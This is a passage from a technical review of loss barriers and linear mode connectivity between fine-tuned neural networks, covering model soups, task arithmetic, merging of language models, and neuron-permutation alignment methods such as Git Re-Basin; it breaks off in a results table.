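Average accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples was almost the same in the two clusters, at 84.4% and 83.9%. The clusters differed on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that use shortcuts. For example, "the nurse phoned the pilot" does not imply "the pilot phoned the nurse", although the words are identical. On such pairs the larger cluster averaged 30.1% accuracy and the smaller one 9.6%. The 12 models in the smaller cluster seem to treat a sentence largely as an unordered set of words.

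Models in the larger cluster had a different shortcut. They were more likely to treat a sentence as implying any complete grammatical part of it, so that "if the nurse phoned, the pilot left" would imply that the nurse phoned. This mistake requires some sensitivity to syntax. Juneja and colleagues therefore call the two basins syntax-aware and syntax-unaware, which is more accurate than calling them good and bad.

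With clusters of 88 and 12 models, about one randomly chosen pair in five has a model in each basin. A mismatch in neuron order is unlikely to explain the split, because Juneja and colleagues ran an algorithm from *Git Re-Basin* to match neurons between models and it left every neuron where it was. They concede that the algorithm might have missed a better ordering.

The new output layer may be part of the cause. Its starting weights differed between runs, so the MNLI models did not begin fine-tuning from exactly the same weights. When Juneja and colleagues trained the output layer alone before training the whole network, the strong clustering disappeared, although a slight outlier remained. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, all 48 models seem to have started with the same output layer and differed only in data order. Only one had substantial barriers to the others,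 and it also did better than the rest on sentences from unfamiliar sources. Data order alone can therefore separate siblings, but it rarely did on this task.

Models fine-tuned on the third task, recognizing duplicate questions, also formed two clusters, but the link to generalization was weaker. The clusters differed by only about one point on a diagnostic set with reordered words (F1 scores of 0.436 and 0.424), and ordinary validation performance predicted a model's cluster better than the diagnostic score did. The split persisted as fine-tuning continued. Some models near the boundary drifted toward the larger cluster, while those near the middle of either cluster moved further into it.

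Models fine-tuned from another checkpoint may not divide this way. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned versions did better on the word-overlap pairs and formed no clear clusters on MNLI, although the barriers between them were of similar size.

### Learning rate and inherited shortcuts

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues controlled which shortcut a network learned. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance unaffected. A model that ignores the background of an image and one that relies on it are dissimilar by this definition, even if both classify every ordinary test image correctly.

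Lubana and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images to which they had added a small box whose position revealed the class, and the networks learned to use the box. They then fine-tuned the networks on images without boxes. After using an algorithm to match the neurons of each network with those of its fine-tuned version, they measured accuracy along the line between the two.

With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network generally stayed linearly connected to the original on images with boxes and still relied on the box. With a large rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network ignored the box. If the box had predicted the class perfectly during pretraining, however, a barrier appeared even at a small learning rate. In that case the original network had learned nothing useful about the pictures themselves, so fine-tuning had to build a new mechanism.

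A fine-tuned model's reliance on the box, inherited from pretraining, could be almost undetectable in ordinary tests. In a related experiment, 60% of the pretraining images had boxes, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without boxes and a small learning rate.

| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
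| Box in the correct position | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, unrelated picture | 90.1% | 8.8% |

Both fine-tuned models appear to work well on images without boxes. Only the other rows show that the first still follows the box even when it contradicts the picture. The second column comes from a method that Lubana and colleagues designed to push a network out of its original basin by adding two terms to the training loss. One term raises the loss on the line back to the original network, and the other makes the network represent images with and without boxes alike. The second term trains directly against the shortcut, so leaving the basin can't explain all of the improvement, but removing either term made the method work less well.

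Based on these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two trained networks are not linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, they use different mechanisms. They prove a version of this for a simple network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments in other cases. A researcher who finds a barrier must also rule out the possibility that it appeared because the search for the right neuron order failed.

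Lubana and colleagues note that models with different mechanisms can sometimes be linearly connected, particularly when the mechanisms are of similar complexity. Siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, may therefore average well even if they solve a task in different ways. The paper's experiments compare a network with its own fine-tuned version instead of comparing two siblings, but siblings can differ in the same way. If one team fine-tunes a checkpoint with a small learning rate and another uses a large one, the first model may keep a shortcut that the second has lost.

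### More pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable

Kwok and colleagues tested whether longer pretraining ties models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint more closely together. They disturbed one of two otherwise identical fine-tuning runs, as they had in their experiments on training from random weights.

The expectation held for small image models. A ResNet-50 was pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, or the other way round. When fine-tuning started from a checkpoint saved 0.24% of the way through pretraining, barriers resembled those in ordinary training. When it started from much later checkpoints, barriers stayed at 0.01 or below for perturbations of up to 1% of the usual initialization scale.

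Language models behaved differently. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with published intermediate checkpoints, starting from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, QNLI (does this sentence contain the answer to this question?) and RTE (does one sentence follow from another?), the final checkpoint led to the largest barriers. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on grade-school math problems, starting from checkpoints saved after about 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text). More pretraining again led to higher barriers.

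The cause isn't simply that these models process language. Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned several vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to images. One had been pretrained on a larger dataset and then trained further on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Its barriers were about ten times those of a same-sized model without the extra training.

Kwok and colleagues speculate that long pretraining overfits a model to its pretraining data and makes it brittle. As support, they point out that before fine-tuning, the final MultiBERT checkpoint was less accurate on QNLI and RTE than the earlier ones. But all of those scores were between 44% and 54%, about what guessing would achieve on tasks with two possible answers. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate on both tasks, reaching 91% on QNLI compared with 84% for the earliest. It is still unclear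 why fine-tuning was nevertheless least stable from this checkpoint.

In the BERT experiments, models separated by larger barriers had less similar activations on the two tasks where Kwok and colleagues compared activations. The distance between the models' weights had little or no relation to the barrier, which is another reason not to treat two siblings as connected just because their weights are close.

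### Current kinds of language model

BERT is small and old by current standards. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, tested newer language models, which developers usually release as a base model and an "instruct" version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Wang mixed the two versions' weights linearly in steps of 10% and measured the loss on Wikipedia text in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. A rise of one nat means that the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

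| Fine-tuned model | Further training | Loss between it and its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, instruct versions | instruction-following | no barrier |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct version | instruction-following | rises by about 2.7 nats |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | continued pretraining on specialized data | rises by 6.7 to 7.8 nats |

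For the four models in the first row, loss fell steadily from the instruct version to the base model, which was 0.04 to 0.09 nats better on this text. These results extend the no-barrier finding to models with up to 8 billion weights, but only between a parent and its child. They don't prove that two siblings are connected, because two networks can each have a low-loss line to a third without having one between them, as the paths with one bend show. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) appeals to linear mode connectivity between two fine-tuned siblings to argue that mixing the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of a language model produces working models.

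The lines may be flat because large models tolerate many small changes to their weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of several language models and tracked their benchmark scores. The scores barely changed until the noise reached a certain size, and then they collapsed. Larger models tolerated more noise. Chen and colleagues also call the tolerated region a basin, but it surrounds a single model.

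Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction to move the weights, and a short step that way destroyed every ability they tested. Actual fine-tuning moved the weights in directions more damaging than random ones but less damaging than the worst. A small distance from the checkpoint therefore makes a working mixture more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Llama-3.2-1B, the exception among Wang's instruct models, fits this account. It was one of the smallest models in the study, and its instruct version had moved furthest from the base. The instruct weights differed from the base weights by about 16% of their size on average, compared with 0.6% for Mistral-7B. Most of the increase in loss came from the last transformer block. Replacing only that block with the base model's version raised the loss by up to about 2.8 nats, while doing the same with most of the other blocks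 had almost no effect.

The coding and math models are stronger counterexamples. Both started from the Qwen2.5 base model and then went through further pretraining. A 6.7-nat rise in loss cuts the average probability of the correct token by a factor of about 800, so the mixtures are useless. The size of the rise is uncertain for two reasons. Wang measures it from the fine-tuned model's loss instead of from the average of the base and fine-tuned models' losses. Wang also describes mixing the transformer blocks, and if the input and output layers stayed fixed, some of the rise could come from a mismatch between them and the blocks. Neither problem makes it likely that these models are connected to their base as the instruct versions are.

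A barrier is therefore poor evidence against a shared checkpoint, especially when one of the models has been trained much further. As with a shared seed, comparing the weights directly can still detect the relationship. Wang found that the weights of four coding and math models had an average cosine similarity of between 0.53 and 0.75 with those of their base models, compared with more than 0.99 for the instruct versions. When Wang randomly reordered the neurons in one block of a base model as a control, the similarity between the affected weights and those of the instruct version fell from about 1 to 0.002. The coding and math models' scores above 0.5 suggest that they have kept much of the base model's neuron order, even though mixing their weights with the base model's no longer works.

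## Averaging and merging fine-tuned models

Models fine-tuned from the same base usually have no loss barrier between them, so averaging their weights usually produces a working model, and sometimes one that outperforms every model in the average. Since 2022, developers have used this to combine fine-tuned models without further training. The evidence a successful merge provides about ancestry depends on why the merge succeeded and on how well the base model would have performed alone.

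### Model soups

Fine-tuning requires choices, known as hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the amount of data augmentation. Developers usually fine-tune a checkpoint many times with different choices, keep the model with the best accuracy on held-out data, and discard the others. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the models instead. If $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ are the weights of the fine-tuned models, the uniform soup is

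$$\theta_{\text{soup}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i .$$

A greedy soup leaves out models that make the average worse:

1. Sort the models by accuracy on held-out data and start with the best one.
2. Add the next model to the average.
3. Keep it only if held-out accuracy does not fall, then return to step 2.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times with random hyperparameters. They tested the resulting models on ImageNet and on five related datasets with less familiar images, such as sketches.

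| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on the five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The ensemble runs every model and averages their outputs, while a soup takes no more compute to run than one model. The greedy soup used only 5 of the 72 models. With ViT-G, a larger model, a greedy soup of 14 models reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time. The best of the 58 individual models reached only 90.78%, even when selected by test accuracy. Gains on text classification were smaller.

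The uniform soup did slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues found that uniform soups beat the best single model only when every model in them was accurate. They also found barriers between some siblings, mainly those fine-tuned with high learning rates. These models were also less accurate, so the greedy procedure left them out.

### Adding and subtracting task vectors

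A soup combines models fine-tuned for one task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined models fine-tuned for different tasks. They defined a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, $\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_0$, and built a new model by adding several of these vectors to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_i\tau_i$$

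The scaling factor $\lambda$ was chosen on held-out data. With two task vectors and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the result is the average of the two fine-tuned models.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, including handwritten digits, traffic signs and satellite photographs, and then merged the resulting models. They measured a merged model's accuracy on each task as a percentage of the accuracy of the model fine-tuned for that task. Merges of two models averaged 98.9%, and the best merge of all eight averaged 91.2%.

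However, CLIP can already do some of these tasks without fine-tuning. Across three model sizes, the base models averaged 48% to 65% accuracy on the eight tasks, compared with 90% to 94% for the specialists. An unmodified base model would therefore score roughly 54% to 69% on the scale where the merge scored 91.2%. Adding the task vectors improved the model a great deal, but the base model's existing abilities account for most of the merged model's score.

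Subtracting a task vector reduces a model's ability at that task. For the largest CLIP model, subtraction cut average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. When Ilharco and colleagues instead used random vectors with the same size in each layer as a control, accuracy was 60.9% on the target tasks and 72.9% on ImageNet. So the direction of a task vector contains information about the task, but a random change of the same size does the base model little harm.

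### Why small changes average well

Consider one output of the network for one input, and write it as a function of the weights, $f(\theta)$. If fine-tuning changes the base weights $\theta_0$ by a small amount $\tau$, the output changes by approximately the gradient times $\tau$:

$$f(\theta_0+\tau)\approx f(\theta_0)+\nabla f(\theta_0)\cdot\tau$$

Now average two siblings, with updates $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

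$$f\Big(\theta_0+\frac{\tau_1+\tau_2}{2}\Big)\approx f(\theta_0)+\tfrac12\nabla f(\theta_0)\cdot\tau_1+\tfrac12\nabla f(\theta_0)\cdot\tau_2\approx\frac{f(\theta_1)+f(\theta_2)}{2}$$

To first order, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs, so the merged model behaves like an ensemble. Ensembles often beat their members because some of the errors cancel. The usual classification loss is also convex in the outputs, so in this approximation the loss of the merged model can't exceed the average of the two models' losses, and there is no barrier between them.

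Crisostomi gives a related account, in which task vectors are approximate gradients. If fine-tuning took one gradient step on all of a task's data, the sum of two task vectors would equal the step for training on both tasks together. After the first step, the two runs compute their gradients at different weights, so the sum no longer matches joint training exactly.

The first-order argument fails as the updates grow. Including the second-order terms gives the difference between the averaged model and the ensemble:

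$$f\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big)-\frac{f(\theta_1)+f(\theta_2)}{2}\approx-\tfrac18(\tau_1-\tau_2)^{\top}H(\tau_1-\tau_2)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at the base weights. Doubling the length of both updates quadruples the error. But the error depends on the difference between the updates, so two siblings that moved in nearly the same direction can still average well at some distance from the base.

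Experiments with learning rates are consistent with this. Wortsman and colleagues derived a formula for the difference in loss between a soup and an ensemble, assuming that outputs are close to linear in the weights. The formula predicted the measured differences well once they excluded the highest learning rate, which had moved models far from the base. Ilharco and colleagues found that raising the learning rate reduced the accuracy of merged models faster than that of the individual models.

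Adding task vectors can fail even if the network is linear in its weights. On an input from the first task, the second task vector changes the output by $\nabla f(\theta_0)\cdot\tau_2$, which is harmless only if this change is small. If the network is not linear, the second-order terms add an interaction between the tasks, $\tau_1^{\top}H\tau_2$.

Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were usually close to orthogonal, and speculated that this keeps interference low. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats approximate orthogonality as a critical assumption of the method, though it warns that nonlinear interactions limit the analogy with vector addition. But orthogonality ($\tau_1\cdot\tau_2=0$) doesn't make either interference term zero, so it isn't quite the right condition. Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions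 are also almost always close to orthogonal, so the observation alone does little to explain why the merges worked.

### Cross-task linearity

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, tested whether the linear approximation also holds inside the network. Let $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ be the activations in layer $\ell$. Two models have cross-task linearity if, at every layer and for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

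$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)\approx\alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_1)+(1-\alpha)f^{(\ell)}(\theta_2).$$

When two siblings were fine-tuned on different tasks, the merged model's activations generally matched a mix of the siblings' activations in both direction and length, even where the siblings were not linearly mode connected. Each sibling may do badly on the other's task, so the loss on either task can change a lot along the line between their weights while the activations still mix smoothly.

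Pretraining mattered more than the length of fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 networks for 0 to 20 epochs on part of CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned them on other classes, and the approximation improved with more pretraining. Without pretraining, the two networks share only a random start, so this is further evidence that sharing a trained checkpoint has an effect beyond that of sharing random weights. Zhou and colleagues also argued theoretically that the property is linked to a flat loss landscape and a short distance between the models, which is broadly consistent with the second-order term above.

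### Agreement between updates

It is unclear whether siblings merge better when their updates agree. Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between the updates of pairs of CLIP models and found that averaging helped more when the angle was larger. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026), where they merged all 2,415 possible pairs of 70 CLIP models that Wortsman and colleagues had released. Many merges were worse than the better of the two original models on both ImageNet and the five other datasets, and only a subset of pairs with well-aligned updates improved on both.

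The two studies used different baselines. Wortsman and colleagues compared the merged model's accuracy with the average of its two parents' accuracies, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared it with the better parent's accuracy. If one parent has 80% accuracy and the other 70%, a merged model with 77% beats the average of 75% but not the better parent.

They also used different merging methods. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used Model Stock, which scales the average update in each layer according to the cosine of the angle between the two updates:

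$$W_{\text{merged}}=W_0+\frac{2\cos\alpha}{1+\cos\alpha}\cdot\frac{\tau_1+\tau_2}{2}$$

If the cosine is 0.9, the merge keeps about 95% of the average update. At 0.1 it keeps 18%, and at zero it returns the base model's weights. Merging two poorly aligned models therefore undoes most of their fine-tuning, which helps explain why the result does worse than a model fine-tuned on ImageNet. Plain averaging might have worked for some of those pairs.

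Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues do have evidence that avoids this problem. They built a greedy soup that admitted models by the similarity of their updates, without checking held-out accuracy, and it performed about as well as the ordinary greedy soup. Agreement therefore seems useful for screening models. But a similarity filter may also reject models that high learning rates moved far from the base model, so the test doesn't separate the effect of agreement from that of distance.

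The second-order formula suggests that the best pairs to average are siblings whose updates differ, but not by too much. Averaging siblings with almost identical updates is safe but brings little benefit, because they make the same errors. As the updates diverge, the benefit of combining the models grows, but so does the error from averaging their weights instead of their outputs.

### What the base model already knew

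In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) asked why some fine-tuned models keep what they learned after merging and others lose it. They mostly studied LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that are trained while the base model stays fixed. They scored each adapter's mergeability as its average performance on its own task after merging with several random groups of other adapters.

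In their first experiment, Rahamim and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on questions about individual people, places and things, each with eight possible answers. The base model got 824 of 1,931 questions wrong. For each question it missed, they trained a separate adapter on the relevant Wikipedia page, which corrected 639 answers. They then merged each successful adapter with 50 others at a time.

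The scores varied more than chance would explain. Adapters merged better when the base model had already given the correct answer almost as high a probability as its first choice. The size of an adapter's update barely correlated with its score (about 0.1). The most mergeable adapters also did well whichever adapters they were merged with, so the choice of partners seems to have mattered little here.

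A second experiment used adapters for Mistral-7B, a larger model, on 81 language tasks. Tasks on which the base model was already accurate had higher scores after merging, but this is partly because the score is the merged model's accuracy. If merging erased every adapter, each task's score would equal the base model's accuracy, and the same pattern would appear. A better measure would be the fraction of the improvement from fine-tuning that survives merging.

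The question-answering experiment doesn't have this flaw, since the base model got all of those questions wrong. But it still suggests that the base model contributes much of what is needed to answer them. If the base model ranked the right answer a close second, a small remnant of the adapter's effect is enough to put it first.

The finding also depends on the merging method. Rahamim and colleagues mainly used KnOTS, an algorithm that aligns the adapters' updates before combining them. When they simply averaged the adapters of another model, Qwen2.5-3B, the relationship disappeared. Nearly all adapters either always survived or never did, leaving few intermediate scores to compare. The relationship did appear under plain averaging when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of training adapters.

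Update size was also somewhat relevant. Among the 81 tasks, the adapters with the lowest scores had updates that were, on average, 1.6 to 2 times as large as the others'. This fits the first-order argument, under which large updates should cause problems but differences among small ones should matter little.

### Comparing merges with the base model

If siblings have moved only a little from a good base model, their merge may do well because it is still nearly that base model. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, made this comparison for two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models. For each one they collected 12 publicly released fine-tuned versions, merged random subsets of them, and tested the results on 16 general benchmarks. The figures for task arithmetic, averaged over the four base models, were:

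| Number of fine-tuned models merged | Share that beat the base model | Average difference from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 points |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 points |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 points |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 points |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 points |

Most of the fine-tuned models were worse than their base. Merging two of them restored roughly the base model's accuracy, and someone who compared the merge only with its parents could easily mistake this for a gain over the base. Merges of six or more models consistently beat the base, but only by about one point. The benchmarks cover general abilities, so they don't show whether the merges kept the specialized skills the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

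Hitit and colleagues also report that merges often beat the best single fine-tuned model. That comparison is hard to trust, because in their figures 75% of the individual Qwen3-4B models score higher than the supposed best one. The comparison with the base model doesn't depend on which fine-tuned model is considered best.

Hitit and colleagues tested six methods, and the two that moved the weights furthest did worst. Task arithmetic generally stayed within a distance of 50 from the base model. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which reshape the main directions of the combined update, typically moved 100 to 300 or more, and with 12 models they lost 2.4 and 5.4 points on average. The researchers suggest that these merges leave the base model's basin. But the two methods also change the direction of the update, so distance may not be the only cause.

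These results limit the evidence of ancestry that a successful merge provides. Networks with no common origin are rarely as close in weight space as models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, so a short distance is already a sign of a shared checkpoint. Once two models are known to be close, a working average adds little further evidence. It doesn't show that they learned the same things during fine-tuning, since CLIP kept most of its accuracy even after a random weight change as large as a task vector.

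Stronger evidence would be a merged model that gains from each parent an ability the base model lacks. The merges of eight CLIP models come close, with accuracy far above the base model's. Such a gain requires the parents' updates to work together, which would be very unlikely if the parents' neurons were in unrelated orders.

### Mixing in a few percent of another model

A merge can also work without a shared basin if one model supplies nearly all the weights. Fan, Hou and colleagues (*Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, 2026) merged Qwen models of different sizes, which presumably didn't start from the same weights, although they come from one developer and probably share much of their training data. To combine Qwen2.5-14B with Qwen2.5-32B, they copied the smaller model into a network with the larger one's shape and set most of the additional weights to zero, which barely changed what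 the smaller model could do. They then averaged the two models' weights in different proportions, without matching the neurons.

| Share of the 32B model | Accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school math) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88.0% |
| 10% | 80.6% |
| 20% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 45.0% |
| 80% | 86.0% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 100% | 90.1% |

An equal mixture of these models is useless, so they are not linearly connected. A mixture weighted 90% toward the 32B model scored slightly higher than that model alone, but when answers also had to be in the expected format, the mixture scored 67.9%, compared with 80.2% for the 32B model.

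A merge with a 98% share of the 32B model averaged 74.8% accuracy over 16 benchmarks, compared with 74.2% for the 32B model alone. Fan and colleagues' headline figure of 75.3% uses the best proportion for each benchmark, so no single merged model achieved it.

A small enough change to any network's weights has little effect on its performance, so a merge that is 98% one model should work almost regardless of what the other 2% contains. A merge is evidence of a shared basin only if it works near equal proportions, or preferably along the whole line between the two models. For the same reason, task arithmetic that works with a small scaling factor $\lambda$ is weak evidence of a shared basin.

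The small gains are harder to explain. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues cut the 32B model down to the shape of Qwen2.5-3B by discarding layers and parts of its weight matrices, then mixed a little of what remained into the 3B model. With a 2% share, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.7% to 70.3%. Random noise of a similar size raised it to 68.1%, about half the gain. On the sentence-inference task RTE, the merge raised accuracy from 64.3% to 72.6%, while noise raised it only to 65.7%.

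Noise doesn't account for the whole improvement. Fan and colleagues attribute the rest to abilities transferred from the larger model, which would require some correspondence between the two models' weights. But trained weights differ from random noise in other ways too, such as how their sizes vary within and between layers. A better control would reorder the larger model's neurons at random before cutting it down and mixing it in. This would preserve those statistics but destroy any correspondence between neurons, so any gain that remained could not be due to matching features.

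## Aligning independently trained networks by reordering their neurons

Independently trained networks, unlike those with a common ancestor, have no shared neuron order. If that is the only obstacle to averaging their weights, reordering one network's neurons to match the other's should remove the loss barrier between them, and they would then merge as easily as networks with a common ancestor.

### The permutation conjecture

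Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that, for most of the networks SGD could find for a task, the neurons in each can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of the networks.

The conjecture covers only networks above an unspecified minimum width, and only solutions that SGD is likely to reach. It leaves out the rescaling of ReLU units because SGD tends to balance the sizes of the weights, whereas all neuron orders are equally likely.

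The conjecture says that each network has one neuron order that works with all the others, which is stronger than saying that some reordering connects any given pair. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* distinguishes these versions and gives evidence for one of intermediate strength, in which a single reordering connects two networks at matching points in their training. The paper conjectures that the strong version is possible for sufficiently wide networks.

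Entezari and colleagues proved that, for two untrained networks with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $h$ units, some reordering of the hidden units brings the mixed network's output within roughly $h^{-1/(2d+4)}$ of the same mixture of the two networks' outputs. Intuitively, a wide enough layer of random units contains a near-copy of almost any other random unit. But the bound shrinks slowly as the layer widens. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the exponent is −1/1572, and halving the bound would take a layer $2^{1572}$ times as wide. The bound is therefore almost uninformative for networks of realistic size.

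For trained networks, they relied mainly on an indirect test involving more than 3,000 networks. They compared the barriers between independent networks with those between randomly reordered copies of a single network, for which the conjecture is true by construction. The barriers were similar and changed with width and depth in nearly the same way. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa object in *Git Re-Basin* that the barriers could also look similar if independent networks had barriers that no reordering can remove, so the result is weaker support for the conjecture than it seems.

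Entezari and colleagues also searched directly for good neuron orders with simulated annealing, a general-purpose method that tries random changes. It removed the barrier between some simple networks on MNIST but made no progress on VGG or ResNet.

### Matching neurons by their activations

Ainsworth and colleagues replaced this slow search with three algorithms, each of which keeps network A fixed and reorders network B. The simplest is activation matching. Run the same inputs through both networks and record one layer, which gives matrices $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ with a row per unit and a column per input. The algorithm finds the permutation that brings B's activations closest to A's:

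$$P=\arg\min_P\lVert Z_A-PZ_B\rVert_F^2=\arg\max_P\,\langle P,\;Z_AZ_B^{\top}\rangle_F$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The two forms are equivalent because reordering doesn't change the overall size of B's activations, so only the cross term depends on the order.

Each entry of $Z_AZ_B^{\top}$ is a similarity score for one unit of A and one unit of B, and it is high when the two are active on the same inputs. A permutation picks exactly one entry from each row and column. The task is therefore to pair off the units so that the total score is as high as possible, which is known as the linear assignment problem. Suppose two three-unit layers have these scores:

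| | Unit B1 | Unit B2 | Unit B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Unit A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Unit A3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A greedy method takes the largest entry first, pairing A1 with B1 (0.9). It then pairs A3 with B3 (0.7), which leaves A2 with B2 (0.2), for a total of 1.8. But A2 has only one good match, B1, while A1 matches B2 almost as well as it matches B1. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.7 = 2.35, the highest total of the six possible assignments.

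Standard algorithms find the best assignment exactly, in time polynomial in the number of units. Activation matching is also simple because it treats each layer separately. However, an assignment pairs every unit with a unit in the other network, even if no good match exists.

### Matching neurons by their weights

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering $\pi$ that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. The idea, as *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) explains, is that if the two sets of weights are nearly equal, the networks between them should behave like the originals. For a network with $L$ weight matrices, the objective is

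$$\arg\min_\pi\lVert\theta_A-\pi(\theta_B)\rVert^2=\arg\max_{P_1,\dots,P_{L-1}}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\langle W_\ell^{A},\;P_\ell W_\ell^{B}P_{\ell-1}^{\top}\big\rangle_F$$

where $P_0$ and $P_L$ leave the inputs and outputs in their usual order. Each hidden layer's permutation appears in two terms of the sum, because a unit's incoming weights are in one matrix and its outgoing weights are in the next. How well two units match therefore depends on the order of the units in the neighbouring layers.

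With one hidden layer, this is still a linear assignment problem. With two or more, it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Ainsworth and colleagues proved this by showing that weight matching includes the quadratic assignment problem, a classic NP-hard problem. Imagine placing factories on an equal number of sites, with $C$ listing the flow of goods between factories and $D$ the distances between sites. The goal is to minimize the total of flow times distance:

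$$\min_P\;\langle PCP^{\top},\,D\rangle_F$$

Unlike the factory problem, weight matching allows one permutation for the rows of a matrix and another for the columns. The proof removes that freedom by adding a large multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, to $C$ and subtracting it from $D$. With permutations $P$ and $Q$, the objective then contains the term $-\lambda^2\,\mathrm{tr}(PQ^{\top})$, which is lowest when $P=Q$. If $\lambda$ is large enough, this term outweighs all the others, so the best solution must have $P=Q$, which leaves the factory problem. A fast exact algorithm for weight matching would therefore solve that problem too.

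Ainsworth and colleagues settled for an approximate algorithm:

1. Start with every layer of B in its existing order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the others fixed. Score each pair of units by the similarity of both their incoming and outgoing weights, and solve the resulting linear assignment problem.
3. Repeat with the other layers, in random order, until nothing changes.

Every change brings the weights closer together and the number of orders is finite, so the algorithm must stop, though not necessarily at the best solution. It took 3 seconds on a network with three layers of 512 units and 33 seconds on ResNet-50. In a few tests, Ainsworth and colleagues scrambled a network at random, and the algorithm recovered the original order exactly after three or four passes. So the search can succeed in practice even though the problem is hard in the worst case. However, unscrambling a copy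 is much easier than aligning two different networks, because a perfect match exists.

The algorithm can also detect when networks share a neuron order. For example, it left every neuron in place in Juneja and colleagues' BERT models. Unrelated networks would almost never have matching orders by chance, so this result is evidence that the models once shared weights, even when there is a barrier between them.

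### Learning the order by gradient descent

The remaining algorithm looks for the order that makes the merged network work best. It minimizes the loss at the midpoint:

$$\min_{\tilde\theta}\;\mathcal{L}\Big(\tfrac12\big(\theta_A+\mathrm{proj}(\tilde\theta)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}(\tilde\theta)$ is the reordered version of B closest to $\tilde\theta$, a freely adjustable set of weights. Gradient descent cannot adjust a permutation directly, because permutations are discrete. The algorithm instead uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the loss at $\mathrm{proj}(\tilde\theta)$ but updates $\tilde\theta$ as if the projection step weren't there. Over many updates, $\tilde\theta$ moves far enough for a different reordering of B to become the closest.

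The search starts with $\tilde\theta=\theta_A$, so its initial order is the one that weight matching finds. It gave the best results of the three methods but took far more computation. Like the method for finding the curved paths described earlier, it fits its result to the data until the loss is low, but it has much less freedom because it can only reorder B's neurons.

### Where reordering removed the barrier

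Ainsworth and colleagues obtained these results for independent networks:

| Network | Dataset | Barrier after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | MNIST | zero |
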